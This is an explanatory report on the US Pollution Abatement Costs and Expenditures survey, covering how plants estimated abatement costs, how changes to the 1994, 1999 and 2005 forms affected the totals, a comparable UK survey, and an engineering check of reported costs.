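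Plants kept reporting process changes even as the baseline disappeared. Färe, Grosskopf and Pasurka (2003), in *Estimating Pollution Abatement Costs*, calculate from the published figures that process changes made up 17.4 percent of manufacturers' capital expenditure on air pollution in 1973 and 48.3 percent in 1994, or about $2.1 billion of the 1994 total of $4.3 billion. A much larger share of the air figure therefore came from a category in which plants had to estimate a baseline or use the fallback.

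Part of this increase may come from changes in reporting. Starting in 1992, plants reported pollution monitoring equipment under process changes, while earlier surveys had excluded it. The fallback introduced that year also allowed plants to report whole projects. Refineries' spending on cleaner fuel may have added to the increase. In a separate survey of companies for 1994, petroleum firms classed $1.3 billion of their $2.6 billion in capital spending on air pollution as process changes. Plants may still have moved toward cleaner processes, but the 1973 and 1994 percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

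Färe and colleagues write that the shift also makes operating costs harder to estimate. To work out how much of a cleaner line's electricity counts as abatement, a plant must estimate how much a conventional line would have used.

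## Getting abatement costs out of a plant's accounts

To report an incremental cost, a plant needs to know its actual spending as well as a baseline. Plants usually recorded the actual spending somewhere in their accounts, but rarely under a heading like "pollution abatement". None of the 18 plants that Gallaher and colleagues visited had a dedicated system for tracking environmental costs.

The plant's environmental manager typically did this work, taking the available figures from the company's main accounting system and filling the gaps with professional judgment. Some managers could reuse earlier work. A few paper mills, for example, already estimated their environmental costs for their trade association's occasional surveys.

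### Capital projects

Capital expenditure was the easier half of the form because each project had its own budget and often a purpose code. Such codes were common well before the redesign. *Environmental Cost Accounting for Capital Budgeting* (White, Savage and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 149 management accountants, mostly at medium-sized and large manufacturers, and 67 percent said their firms used "environmental" as a category for capital projects.

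The manager also had to separate out one year's spending. One power station in the trial spent $16 million on a new treatment system in 2003 and $71 million in 2004, so only the $71 million belonged on its 2004 form.

A project's budget can include work that has nothing to do with the environment. A plant loses money whenever it stops production, so if it shuts down a unit to install a scrubber, it makes sense to do other repairs and upgrades at the same time. The cost of that work may end up in the scrubber's budget. Suppose the budget is $2 million and $300,000 of it paid for ordinary maintenance. A manager who reports the whole budget as abatement spending overstates it by $300,000. If the manager knows about the maintenance, this is easier to fix than the spray guns, because the maintenance has its own parts and labor, and somebody could use the work orders to subtract their cost.

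### Operating costs and overhead

Operating costs were harder because plants recorded them together with the costs of production. In the survey by White and colleagues, 68 percent of respondents said their firms always charged environmental staff time to overhead first, and 44 percent said the same of energy. Overhead is a shared account for costs that a firm doesn't charge directly to a product or process.

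Many of these firms later moved the costs from overhead to particular products, most often in proportion to labor hours or production volume. That doesn't show how much a scrubber's electricity costs. When costs are divided by labor hours, a product that takes twice as much labor as another gets twice as much of the electricity bill, even if only the other product needs the scrubber.

In the same survey, 71 percent of respondents said their companies tracked environmental costs. This surprised White and colleagues, who had seen few such systems in their own work with firms and suspected that some respondents defined tracking loosely. The plant visits ten years later suggest they were right to be suspicious. Several plants flagged some costs as environmental, which a respondent could reasonably call tracking, but a manager still couldn't print out a total.

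### Labor

To estimate labor, managers typically listed the environmental staff and their pay in a spreadsheet, then added an amount for the hourly workers who ran and repaired the equipment. The figures for environmental staff were fairly reliable, but those for hourly workers often left out people who did a little abatement work among other jobs, such as lab technicians who tested samples and operators who checked small air filters. The visitors often heard that a task took only "5 minutes per day" or "15 minutes per week".

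Five minutes a day is about 30 hours a year, which costs about $820 at $20 an hour plus 35 percent for benefits. One such task hardly matters, but twenty would cost about $16,000.

Those pay rates come from a worked example in the *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines*, which the Census Bureau expanded after the visits. The example plant has four environmental staff, who cost $432,000 a year with benefits. A lab technician spends two hours a day on samples, which adds about $30,000. Production workers spend ten hours a week on each of five air pollution control devices, which adds about $70,000. The total is $532,000, so a manager who counted only the environmental staff would miss almost a fifth of it.

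Leaving out benefits would be a bigger mistake, since it would lower the total by about a quarter. Some managers at the trial plants didn't know whether the wages in their accounting system included benefits.

A manager without timesheets could assume half an hour of labor per device per shift, a rule of thumb from EPA's cost estimates. With three shifts a day, that comes to 10.5 hours a week, close to the ten hours in the example.

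Gallaher and colleagues suggested that plants report their full-time environmental staff separately, so that users of the data could assess the less reliable part of the labor figure by itself. The 2005 form still had a single line for labor.

### Energy

Without separate meters, the manager had to start from a list of motors. The plant in the guidelines' electricity example runs day and night all year, and its abatement equipment needs:

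- 760 horsepower for waste water pumps
- 1,875 horsepower for 25 aerators, which mix air into the waste water
- 1,475 horsepower for air pollution controls and their fans and pumps

The total is 4,110 horsepower. One megawatt is 1,341 horsepower, and the plant pays $38.77 per megawatt-hour, so its electricity use and cost are:

4,110 × 365 × 24 / 1,341 = 26,848 megawatt-hours

26,848 × $38.77 = $1,041,000 (rounded)

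The plant also burns $641,000 of natural gas in a thermal oxidizer, which brings its energy cost for abatement to $1,682,000.

At this price, each horsepower costs about $253 a year, so a manager who forgot a 50-horsepower fan would leave out about $12,700. The calculation also assumes that every motor runs at its full rated power all year. This probably overstates the electricity used, since plants often install equipment with spare capacity. If the motors drew three quarters of their rated power on average, the electricity would cost about $781,000.

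Listing the motors isn't difficult, but a plant can have dozens of pumps and fans, and managers had limited patience for the survey. Several took the ten hours printed on the trial form as the time they were supposed to spend. One plant left out its exhaust fans and the central refrigeration units that served its scrubbers and condensers, because their electricity was too hard to estimate. Leaving out a cost counts it as zero, which is almost certainly less accurate than a rough estimate. For 2005, the Census Bureau told plants without horsepower figures to estimate a share of their total electricity bill instead.

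Gas use was sometimes easier to estimate. One plant had no separate meter for its thermal oxidizer, so it averaged its gas bills from spring and fall, when it used little gas for heating. This average gave a fair estimate of the oxidizer's monthly use.

The fans that both protect workers and push air through a baghouse were a harder case, because even a perfect meter would show only their total power use. Suppose a 100-horsepower fan does both jobs, and a 40-horsepower fan would have been enough to clear the air for the workers. The baghouse then accounts for the other 60 horsepower, or about $15,200 a year at the price in the example. The guidelines don't include a calculation like this. A plant that counted the whole fan would report $25,300, but Gallaher and colleagues thought plants were more likely to leave the cost out.

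Plants that generated their own electricity had no bill to divide. The two power stations in the trial reported no electricity costs for abatement, although their abatement equipment used 1 to 5 percent of what they generated. Staff told the visitors that meters were expensive and would do little or nothing for productivity. The 2005 survey didn't cover power stations, but a factory with its own generators could have the same problem.

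The Census Bureau told these factories to estimate how much of their power went to abatement and value it at the regional market price. Suppose a mill uses 6,000 megawatt-hours for abatement, and the market price is $40 a megawatt-hour. It reports $240,000, even if generating the power cost only $150,000, or $25 a megawatt-hour. The market price is reasonable if the mill could have sold the power, but the survey usually counts only what plants paid out.

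### Materials and contractors

Materials were simpler because the plant had paid a supplier for them, and many, such as the chemicals for treating waste water, had only one use. Managers did miss small items; at one plant, the visitors found that the manager had left out $160 of filter bags (twenty at $8 each). Plants reported in thousands of dollars, so this would usually have been lost in rounding, and the managers who thought such items weren't worth tracking down were probably right.

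Contractors also sent invoices, mostly for handling solid waste, but an invoice could cover more than abatement. A maintenance contractor might work on both production equipment and pollution controls, and some smaller plants had a single contract for trash from the factory, the offices and the cafeteria. The Census Bureau wanted only the cost of handling the factory's waste, but it told plants that couldn't separate it to report the entire amount.

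So plants tended to overstate the cost of mixed trash contracts and understate the cost of unmetered electricity. There's no reason to expect these errors to be the same size and cancel out in a plant's total. A plant with large fans and little trash would probably report too little abatement spending.

### Money recovered

Some abatement equipment recovers materials that the plant can use or sell, as the closed-cycle water system does with its chemicals. If, for illustration, that system costs $200,000 a year to run and recovers $150,000 of chemicals, the plant reports $200,000 as operating costs and $150,000 as a cost offset, which leaves a net cost of $50,000.

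Plants that recovered expensive metals such as platinum had special accounts for them. But when a plant reclaimed and reused a solvent, nobody sent an invoice or a payment. The saving appeared only as a smaller solvent purchase, which the manager might not notice. Offsets from small recycling efforts, such as crushing drums, were also hard to track.

One plant sold sludge that it would otherwise have put in its own landfill. This extended the landfill's life from 25 to 50 years, so the plant had to set aside only about $200,000 a year for closing the site instead of $800,000. The staff didn't know whether the $600,000 difference was a cost offset, and they didn't report it.

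The plant may have been right to leave out the $600,000 offset. If it included the $200,000 in its operating costs, the reported cost already reflected the saving, and subtracting the offset would have counted it twice. If the plant had reported $800,000, it would have needed the offset to get the right net cost. The plant would also have had to leave out the saving if it would have sold the sludge for profit anyway. Plants asked for clearer instructions on landfill savings, but the 2005 guidelines don't mention these savings.

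### Cost centers or hand counts

The trial plants spent 4 to 55 hours on the form, averaging 17. They were volunteers, many from heavily polluting industries, so this average may be too high for a typical plant. But it was well above the estimate of ten hours on the trial form and the eight hours that the Census Bureau later printed for 2005.

Part of the variation came from how plants organized their accounts. Some large plants had environmental cost centers, accounts that collect all the costs of one department or operation. A waste water treatment plant might have its own staff, budget and electricity meter, so its manager could get most of the answer from one report. One large steelworks had several of these centers, including ones for waste water, baghouses and road dust, which together covered most of its environmental costs.

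But managers often didn't know what a cost center included. They had little reason to find out, and some told the visitors that going through the items would take too long. If the waste water department's crew also repaired production pumps, their wages could end up in the abatement total without anyone noticing.

At smaller plants, the manager usually had to pick each item out of the accounting system by hand. These managers tended to know every piece of abatement equipment on the site, so they could better decide what belonged in the survey. But they also had to estimate many costs from scratch, and they sometimes skipped the ones that took too long.

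Cost centers are probably the better starting point, at least for energy, because a meter records the electricity whether or not the manager has time to look for it. A plant could also check once what each center includes and reuse the answer in later years, whereas it would have to redo a hand count each time unless someone kept the spreadsheet.

The survey's designers considered asking plants whether they had environmental cost centers, but decided that this strayed too far from the survey's purpose. They also considered separating electricity from other fuels, since the electricity estimates were less certain, but decided against it because the published tables would contain only total energy costs. The first decision seems like a missed opportunity, because a yes-or-no question would have taken seconds to answer and let researchers compare plants that had cost centers with plants that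 didn't.

Most plants told the visitors that they would set up more formal tracking if the survey became annual, and that this might cut the time they spent on the survey by about half. Such a promise is easy to make, but it is more believable because some paper mills did build tracking systems for their trade association's surveys. The Census Bureau ran the survey only once more, so nobody learned whether the plants would have followed through or how much time it would have saved.

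Better tracking would also have made the figures harder to compare over time. If plants had started to include the fans and five-minute tasks they had left out before, reported abatement costs would have risen even if actual spending had stayed the same.

It would have helped less with integrated process changes, because a plant records the electricity and labor costs of a cleaner production line in a production department's cost center, along with the department's other spending.

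## How the wording of the form changed the totals

The 1994, 1999 and 2005 forms differed in how managers reported their estimate of how much of a cleaner production line was abatement, and this greatly affected the published totals. Manufacturers' capital expenditure and operating costs for abatement add up to $28.5 billion in the Census Bureau's report on 1994 and $14.6 billion in the EPA-sponsored report on 1999. Most of this drop of about half in five years came from changes in the questions.

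### The three forms

| | 1994 | 1999 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "abatement" meant | Treatment, prevention, recycling and disposal, with related monitoring and administration | Only treatment, in the main cost question | Much the same as in 1994 |
| Where plants entered integrated process changes | "Production process enhancements", a capital line for each medium | "Pollution prevention", one amount for everything | "Prevention", one of four capital lines |
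| Capital separate from operating costs? | Yes | Not for prevention, monitoring, administration or site cleanup | Yes, for all abatement |
| Depreciation | Part of operating costs | Not collected | Part of operating costs |
| "Information not available" as an answer | No | Yes | Becker and Shadbegian had advised against it |

The 1994 form had two lines for capital expenditure, "end-of-line" for end-of-pipe controls and "production process enhancements" for integrated process changes. Before 1992, the Census Bureau had called the second category "changes in production process". Plants filled in both lines for air, water and solid waste. They also split operating costs for each of these into five types, filling in fifteen boxes.

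The 1999 form listed eight kinds of prevention. Plants ticked the ones they had carried out, then gave one dollar amount for all of them, which combined equipment with running costs, and air with water and waste. EPA announced that prevention spending came to $2.8 billion for manufacturing, mining and power generation, but the published figures didn't show how much of this was investment and how much was a yearly expense.

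The 1999 survey also used the word "abatement" in two senses. Becker and Shadbegian explain that in the main cost question it covered only treatment, and plants entered disposal, recycling and prevention elsewhere. But the general definition in the instructions included prevention. A plant that followed that definition could have entered the cost of a cleaner production line under abatement and again under prevention. A follow-up survey showed that a fair number of plants had reported some costs twice, and the Census Bureau corrected the obvious cases.

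The designers of the 2005 survey based the form on what plants could report. *Redesign of the 2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditure Survey* (Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian, 2008) describes early interviews in which plants said they could divide capital among treatment, recycling, disposal and prevention. The plants didn't track operating costs by medium, but they had a reasonable idea of each medium's share. So the designers asked for operating costs by type, then for rough percentages by medium and by activity. Researchers lost some detail, such as the energy cost of air pollution control alone, but plants had probably been guessing at much of it.

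### End-of-pipe shares in 1994

The 1994 form separated end-of-pipe controls from process enhancements, so its results give some idea of how much abatement investment depended on plants' own estimates. Process enhancements made up 48 percent of abatement capital for air, 30 percent for water and 38 percent for solid waste, and end-of-pipe controls made up the rest. Across all three, process enhancements came to $3.1 billion of $7.6 billion, or about 41 percent.

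For many of those projects, the plant had to estimate a baseline or use the 1992 fallback. If plants had reported twice the true extra cost on average, correcting the error would cut abatement capital by 24 percent for air, 15 percent for water and about a fifth overall.

The 41 percent is an upper limit on the share that plants had to estimate this way, because process enhancements also included recycling and monitoring equipment, some of which had an ordinary price. The boundary between process enhancements and end-of-line equipment wasn't always clear. The form gave cardboard balers as an example of end-of-line equipment, but it defined process enhancements to include changes that made recycling possible. A plant that bought a baler to recycle its cardboard could have justified reporting it on either line.

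The split between end-of-line equipment and process changes also varied a lot by industry. On a separate form for companies, electric utilities reported that 80 percent of their 1994 capital spending on air pollution abatement went to end-of-line equipment, while petroleum companies reported 50 percent. A confusing instruction about process changes would therefore have distorted the petroleum companies' figures much more than the utilities'.

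### Making 1994 and 1999 comparable

Becker and Shadbegian had access to the confidential returns from individual plants, so they could adjust for many of the differences between the two surveys. They excluded mining and power generation, which the 1999 tables included under "all industries". They also excluded plants with fewer than 20 employees, the apparel industry, and activities that had moved into or out of manufacturing under a new industrial classification.

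End-of-pipe capital spending was relatively easy to compare between the 1994 and 1999 surveys. Adding abatement capital to disposal capital in the 1999 data gives roughly what the 1994 form called end-of-line capital.

Everything else had to go into one large category. The 1999 form combined capital and operating costs for prevention and monitoring, and nobody could separate them afterward, so Becker and Shadbegian combined them for 1994 as well. They also subtracted about $3 billion of depreciation from the 1994 figure, because the 1999 survey hadn't asked about it.

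| | 1994 | 1999 | Change in dollars | Change relative to value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-pipe capital | $4.4 billion | $4.3 billion | −3.9% | −25.9% |
| Operating costs, prevention and other costs | $20.8 billion | $19.5 billion | −5.8% | −27.3% |
| Total | $25.2 billion | $23.8 billion | −5.5% | −27.1% |

The apparent halving is now a fall of 5.5 percent. Becker and Shadbegian's main result is a larger fall, 27 percent, because it compares spending with value added, which is roughly the value of manufacturers' output minus the cost of the materials and energy used to make it. Value added grew by almost 30 percent over the period, so abatement spending per $1,000 of value added fell from $17.92 to $13.07. Adjusted only for inflation, spending fell by about 13 percent.

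The most surprising fall was in spending on prevention. Becker and Shadbegian calculated the highest possible figure for 1999 by assuming that all the money reported for prevention and monitoring was capital spending. Even then, this spending had fallen by a third relative to value added, although they were sure that prevention and monitoring had become more common. They suggest that plants may have been doing prevention mainly to become more efficient. If so, plants were right not to report it, and cleaner production would have disappeared from the survey as it became more profitable.

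They also looked at four heavily polluting industries:

- Oil refineries' spending fell by 60 percent relative to value added, from $218 to $87 per $1,000.
- Makers of plastic materials and resins reported 16 percent less.
- Steel mills reported 11 percent more.
- Pulp mills probably reported about 8.5 percent more, though the true change could be anywhere from a 3 percent fall to a 20 percent rise, because the Census Bureau had withheld some figures to protect confidentiality.

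The fall in refineries' reported spending may be partly real, since their 1994 figures included equipment for making cleaner fuel and some of those projects may have ended. The increases at steel and pulp mills are some evidence against the idea that the 1999 form lowered everyone's answers. But a form that was vague about process changes would have affected refineries more than most industries.

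### Why the 1999 figures looked too low

Becker and Shadbegian doubted that spending had really fallen so much. A shift toward cleaner industries couldn't explain why refineries, one of the dirtiest industries, reported so much less. Nor could fewer purchases of new scrubbers explain why operating costs had fallen by at least 14 percent relative to value added, since plants still had to run the old ones. They concluded that problems with the 1999 survey were a more likely explanation.

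Plants received the form in September 2000 and had to recall costs going back to January 1999. They had also gone several years without a survey, so some had probably stopped keeping records of these costs.

In 1994, plants were instructed to include the extra cost of cleaner fuels and materials, but the 1999 instructions left this out. The 1999 form also had space for only one operating cost figure per medium instead of five. A manager who sees separate lines for wages, energy and contractors is less likely to forget one of them.

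The form also had a box marked "Information not available or not collected to provide an estimate". The instructions asked plants to estimate if they could, but the box made it easy for a busy manager not to. The follow-up survey found that most plants that ticked it had costs they hadn't estimated. Others may have meant that they spent nothing, or that they weren't confident in the figure they had entered. Clerks didn't record reported zeros, so in the data a plant that had spent nothing looked the same as one that hadn't answered.

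The Census Bureau filled in some missing operating costs with its own estimates, but it didn't do this for prevention spending. If a plant ticked the box to say it had installed a cleaner process but gave no cost, that spending was left out of the total. Staff also corrected figures that looked implausibly high but not ones that looked implausibly low, so their corrections could only lower the totals.

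The position of a question may also have affected the totals. The question about spending on pollution that crosses media, such as air and water together, moved from the last page of the 1994 form to the second page of the 1999 form, and reported spending rose from about $84 million to $344 million. Part of the increase may have come from plants that used the more prominent line for costs they couldn't divide between air and water.

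Double reporting, by contrast, raised the 1999 total, and so did certain government fees that the 1994 survey had excluded. Becker and Shadbegian don't estimate how much each problem contributed, so their list gives good reasons to distrust the 27 percent but no better estimate.

They recommended that future forms drop the "not available" box, because a plant can surely estimate its own costs better than the Census Bureau can. That seems right. In the pilot of the redesigned form, only about 1 percent of respondents failed to give a total for operating costs.

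### The 444 plants

The Census Bureau mailed the pilot form to 2,051 establishments in July 2005, asking about 2004. By early October, 1,217 had sent back answers that Becker and Shadbegian could use. They compared these answers with the 1994 returns because, unlike the engineers in the pretest, they had no independent estimates.

About 13 percent of respondents reported no operating costs for abatement. Becker and Shadbegian found this hard to believe, because most of the sample came from heavily polluting industries, and they suspected that some plants weren't telling the truth. Some forms for power stations had also gone to company offices. The 15 industries with the highest abatement operating costs in 1994 all reported lower costs relative to their shipments in 2004.

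The two surveys had sampled different plants, which could have explained the drop, so Becker and Shadbegian matched the records and found 444 plants with usable answers for both years.

| Operating cost | Average change, adjusted for inflation | Average change relative to shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Total, without depreciation | −21% | −11% |
| Salaries and wages | +28% | +35% |
| Energy | +30% | +34% |
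| Materials and supplies | −26% | −19% |
| Contract work and services | −46% | −38% |
| Air | +14% | +19% |
| Water | −49% | −40% |
| Solid waste | −48% | −35% |

These aren't ordinary percentages. For each plant, Becker and Shadbegian divided the change by the average of the two years' spending:

(spending in 2004 − spending in 1994) / [0.5 × (spending in 2004 + spending in 1994)]

They then averaged the results, counting every plant equally. If a plant's spending falls from $100,000 to $81,000, the formula gives −21 percent instead of −19 percent. If spending falls from any amount to zero, it gives −200 percent.

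This matters most for contract work, where an average change of −46 percent could mean either that every plant cut its spending by about 37 percent, or that 23 percent of the plants reported nothing in 2004 and the rest didn't change. In the second case, the most likely explanation might be that some managers overlooked the question.

The pattern of the changes somewhat supports that explanation. Much of plants' contract work is hauling away waste, which could explain why contract work and solid waste fell together. The 1994 form also had a separate question about payments to governments for sewage and waste collection, which came to about $1.6 billion that year. The total on the redesigned form was a sum of different types of cost, and a manager might not think of the city's sewer bill as contract work.

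The same figures could also reflect real changes. Plants may have generated less waste, or given contractors' work to their own staff, which would explain why wages rose as contract work fell. The increase in energy costs may partly reflect higher energy prices, since Becker and Shadbegian adjusted every type of cost with the same economy-wide price index.

Comparing the same plants ten years apart couldn't separate the effect of the new form from the effect of time. A better test would have been to send the 1994 form to half the plants in the pilot and the new form to the other half, with both asking about 2004. Any large difference between the halves would then have come from the form.

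### New prompts for 2005

Becker and Shadbegian compared the pilot form with the 1994 form line by line because they thought the risk of missing costs was serious. They found many places where the pilot's wording was less explicit. The 2005 form included a reminder to report incremental costs, lists of typical items under materials and contract work, and references to the relevant parts of the instructions.

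The instructions also got longer, with new lists of what to include and exclude, and examples of incremental costs, such as those for the rotary dryer, the solvents and the low-sulfur coal. The early interviews had already shown that plants needed examples. Gallaher and colleagues mention that plants were confused about routine equipment upgrades that saved energy and so reduced pollution.

The designers dropped some questions, including one from the pilot that asked what percentage of spending went on hazardous pollutants. So many plants had answered 0, 50 or 100 percent that they evidently weren't using the definition. The designers also moved depreciation, a separate item in the pilot, back into operating costs. Depreciation had ranged from 14 to 42 percent of the total in the 15 industries, so leaving it out would have produced another large artificial drop.

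OMB was satisfied with the changes and approved the survey for 2005 to 2007.

Adding the prompts was sensible even though nobody knew whether the fall was real. A reminder to include contract work does little harm at a plant that has none, and without it a manager may forget a waste contract and leave out a large cost. But a prompt can raise reported spending when actual spending hasn't changed. Reported operating costs in 2005 were about 16 percent lower than in 1994 after inflation. The true fall was larger than that if the new form was clearer than the 1994 one, and smaller if it was still less clear.

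### A separate line in the UK survey

The UK also asked companies to report integrated investment separately. The consulting firm URS reported the 2012 results in *Environmental Protection Expenditure by Industry* (2014), which it prepared for the government's environment department. The government needed the figures partly for a questionnaire from the OECD and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office.

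The UK survey used Eurostat's definition of environmental protection, which covers activities whose "main purpose" is to deal with pollution or other environmental damage. This is close to the primary purpose test in PACE. Like US plants, companies reported spending before subtracting any savings. Unlike PACE, the UK survey also counted research and development, which added an estimated £145 million.

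The form had one line for capital expenditure on end-of-pipe equipment and another for integrated processes. On the integrated line, URS asked companies to report the full cost of adapting an existing process, but only the extra cost of installing a new process compared with a less environmentally friendly alternative. This extra cost is the incremental cost that PACE asked for.

These rules are clearer than the 2005 US example of a new technology because they distinguish between adapting a process and installing a new one. But if an adaptation also raises output, the first rule appears to count the whole cost as long as the company decides that the adaptation's main purpose was environmental.

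In 2012, UK companies spent an estimated £128 million on end-of-pipe equipment and £287 million on integrated processes. Because the figures are separate, a reader can treat the first as fairly firm and calculate how much an error in the second could change the total, which the 1999 US form made impossible. If the integrated estimate were off by half in either direction, total capital expenditure would be between about £270 million and £560 million.

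The UK figures are much less useful for tracking changes over time. Integrated processes made up about 31 percent of capital expenditure in 2009, 80 percent in 2010, 20 percent in 2011 and 69 percent in 2012. British industry probably did not change its approach to pollution that often. The survey was voluntary and had only 227 valid responses for 2012, so one company's large project could change the result. URS itself advised "extreme caution" in comparing years.

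Later figures from a larger survey show a different pattern. The Economics Observatory, a British website on economics and policy, reports results from an Office for National Statistics survey of around 3,000 firms. Integrated investment was about £0.1 billion in 2016 and 2017, and rounded to zero in 2018 and 2019. End-of-pipe investment was £0.4 billion in 2019.

Companies may really have stopped investing in cleaner processes. But cleaner equipment may have become standard, leaving no dirtier alternative to compare it with, or companies may have bought it to save money and correctly left it out of their abatement spending. Some respondents may have given up trying to split the cost. Reporting this spending on a separate line makes the decline visible, but doesn't show which of these happened.

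The Economics Observatory's example of integrated spending is a more precise cutting machine that produces less waste. A company would report the extra cost over a cheaper, less precise machine. To do this, it has to work out which cheaper machine it would have bought and decide whether reducing waste was its main purpose. Many companies would want the precise machine anyway because it uses less material.

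## Checking reported costs against engineers' estimates

Comparing two surveys can show that a new form changed plants' answers, but not which answers were more accurate. To find that out, someone has to estimate a plant's abatement costs separately and compare the estimate with what the plant reported. The PACE survey first did this in its 2005 pretest, according to the 2008 paper by Gallaher and colleagues.

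### How the engineers made their estimates

The 18 volunteer plants included four paper mills, three steel plants, two power stations and a refinery, and had between 115 and 2,700 employees each. Each plant had four weeks to fill in the form for 2004. The engineer and economist from RTI then went through the answers with the staff and toured the plant to see what abatement equipment it had.

For capital projects, the team looked up prices in EPA publications, industry documents, construction cost guides and vendors' websites, and adjusted them to 2004 prices and to conditions at the plant. Where sources disagreed, it used the one that most closely matched the plant's equipment. For example, the paper mills had bought oversized electrostatic precipitators that could keep running during maintenance, so the team used the paper industry's prices for that type instead of EPA's older prices for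 standard ones.

For labor, the team usually started with the plant's count of environmental staff and multiplied it by average pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, plus 34 percent for benefits. It then added any work the plant seemed to have missed. For electricity, it multiplied the power needs of the abatement equipment by the state's published industrial price.

The engineers' estimates were only partly independent of the plants' reports. If a plant counted a production manager as environmental staff, the engineers could easily have repeated the mistake in their estimate. At one power station, they estimated the total cost of a new treatment system at $92 million, subtracted the $16 million that the plant said it had spent in 2003, and compared the remaining $76 million with the $71 million it reported for 2004. This comparison could catch a wrong total, but not spending that the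 plant had assigned to the wrong year.

The engineers could also make mistakes. To illustrate how they estimated labor, Gallaher and colleagues calculate the hours needed to run ten air pollution control devices, at half an hour per device per shift, with three shifts a day for 351 days. They get 5,625 hours instead of the correct 5,265. At their hourly rate, the error raises the estimated labor cost from about $212,000 to about $226,000.

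### The results

The team could estimate 74 percent of the costs that plants reported. Most of the rest was for materials and contractors, and the plants' accounts had too little detail about those purchases.

| Cost | Reported by the 18 plants | Share the engineers could check | Reported cost as a percentage of the engineers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment capital | $159.0 million | 98% | 97% |
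| Recycling capital | $0.03 million | None | – |
| Disposal capital | $3.3 million | 8% | 141% |
| Prevention capital | $3.0 million | 5% | 126% |
| **All capital expenditure** | $165.3 million | 95% | 97.5% |
| Salaries and wages | $23.1 million | 76% | 138% |
| Energy | $28.7 million | 58% | 40% |
| Materials and supplies | $19.2 million | 35% | 228% |
| Contract work | $23.9 million | 20% | 153% |
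| **All operating costs** | $94.9 million | 48% | 75.7% |

The percentages in the last column cover only the costs that the engineers could check.

Reported capital expenditure matched the engineers' estimates almost exactly. Reported operating costs were lower than the estimates, mainly because the two power stations left out the unmetered electricity they generated for their own equipment, which the engineers valued at about $26 million. Without those two plants, reported operating costs were 134 percent of the engineers' estimate.

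Reported energy costs also come much closer to the engineers' estimates without the power stations. Together, the other 16 plants reported slightly more than the engineers estimated, even though several had left out fans and other equipment. But the differences between plants were large. An electronics plant reported five times the engineers' estimate, and one paper mill reported 38 percent of its estimate.

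Only 8 of the 18 plants reported total operating costs within 30 percent of the engineers' estimate. A pulp mill reported almost three times the estimate. The refinery reported about a fifth, although the engineers could check less than 4 percent of its operating costs.

The comparison of total costs excludes cost offsets. Plants reported $14.4 million in offsets, and the engineers could check about $2 million of that. They estimated that the $2 million should have been only $124,000. Offsets therefore add another large uncertainty to any net costs calculated from the survey.

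### Why the engineers expected to be too low

A plant can report more than 100 percent of the engineers' estimate without overstating its costs. The engineers expected their estimates to be low because they relied on standard cost manuals, and real plants often spend more than the manuals' figures. A plant may buy a larger system than it needs so that it can expand later, handle surges or stay well below its legal limits. It may also have to run pipes a long way or fit equipment into an awkward space, and an engineer can't price all of this on a short visit.

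Some parts of the method pushed the estimates down, but the electricity prices the engineers used would have made their energy estimates too high. Plants often paid less than the published state price because large users can negotiate. The engineers couldn't verify the lower prices, so they used the published ones.

If the engineers' estimates were 20 percent below the true costs overall, the capital spending that plants reported, which was 97.5 percent of the estimate, would be only 78 percent of the true cost. Reported operating costs, at 134 percent of the estimate, would be about 107 percent of the true cost. Plants would then have reported their capital spending less accurately than their operating costs, even though it matched the engineers' estimates more closely.

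Gallaher and colleagues don't estimate how low their figures were. They note that EPA claims an accuracy of no better than plus or minus 30 percent for its cost estimates of proposed rules, and that missing site details can widen this to 50 percent. An engineering estimate can therefore reveal that a plant left out most of its electricity costs, but it can't confirm that a reported figure is accurate to within a few percent.

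Sometimes neither side could explain a difference. One steel plant reported $589,000 in salaries, but the engineers estimated $302,000. They thought the gap came from different pay rates and from production workers' hours that they hadn't been able to count. They contacted the plant again, but it couldn't give them any more detail.

### The power stations dominated the capital figures

The two power stations reported about $119 million of capital expenditure, 72 percent of the total for all 18 plants. Most of it paid for systems that remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas. These were large, new, end-of-pipe projects with their own budgets, so their costs were among the easiest abatement costs to report and check.

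The 2005 survey didn't include power stations, so the other 16 plants are a better guide to its accuracy. Their reported costs were 11 percent above the engineers' estimate for capital, 34 percent above for operating costs, and about 22 percent above in total. With the power stations included, the reported total was 8 percent below the estimate.

The 22 percent gap is within the engineers' margin of error, and the engineers expected their estimates to be low, so the manufacturers may have reported their costs accurately. But the headline figure of 97.5 percent mostly reflects how well two power stations reported the price of their new treatment equipment.

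### Almost no prevention capital was checked

The engineers checked $156.5 million of the $159.0 million that plants reported as treatment capital, but only $0.15 million of the $3.0 million reported as prevention capital. Ten plants reported prevention capital, and the engineers checked it at two, a chemical plant and a power station.

Judging by the averages that Gallaher and colleagues give for each industry, the chemical plant reported $46,000, exactly the engineers' figure, while the power station reported about $105,000 and the engineers estimated about $74,000. The check on manufacturers' prevention capital therefore covered only one purchase of $46,000, less than 2 percent of what they reported in that category. That match may not mean much, since an exact match is more likely when both figures come from the same invoice.

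One plant elsewhere in the pretest made a much larger mistake. It reported more than $300,000 of capital expenditure for 2004, but its environmental manager told the visitors that it had installed no new abatement equipment that year. He wasn't sure where the number had come from.

Checking the other $2.9 million might not have helped much either. The prevention projects the visitors saw were typically for preventing and containing spills. One plant had removed an underground storage tank that wasn't leaking and installed one above ground. A project like this has one main purpose, so an engineer can look up the price of a tank and compare it with the plant's answer. For a cleaner production line, the engineer would also need a baseline, which a manual of pollution control costs doesn't contain.

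The close match for capital costs is therefore good evidence that plants can accurately report the cost of a scrubber, but almost no evidence about how accurately they report the cost of integrated process changes.

### Baghouses entered as prevention

Plants reported spending an average of 10 percent of their operating costs on prevention, and the steel plants reported 35 percent. But the visitors found very few real prevention activities. Plants that had classified most of their operating costs as prevention had usually misclassified them.

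Baghouses were a common cause. Staff at two plants understood "treatment" to mean a chemical process. A baghouse keeps dust out of the atmosphere without changing it chemically, so they reasoned that it must be prevention. This is a sensible reading of the ordinary words, but in PACE, prevention meant generating less pollution in the first place. The designers renamed the treatment category "treatment/capture" for the 2005 survey.

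This mistake doesn't change a plant's total abatement costs, because it only shifts spending from one category to another. But it matters a lot to anyone using the prevention figures to study cleaner production. A steel plant with large baghouses could appear to be a leader in prevention without having changed how it makes steel.

The new name probably helped, but nobody repeated the visits to check. Manufacturers attributed 17 percent of operating costs to prevention in 2005, and some of that could still have been the cost of running baghouses.

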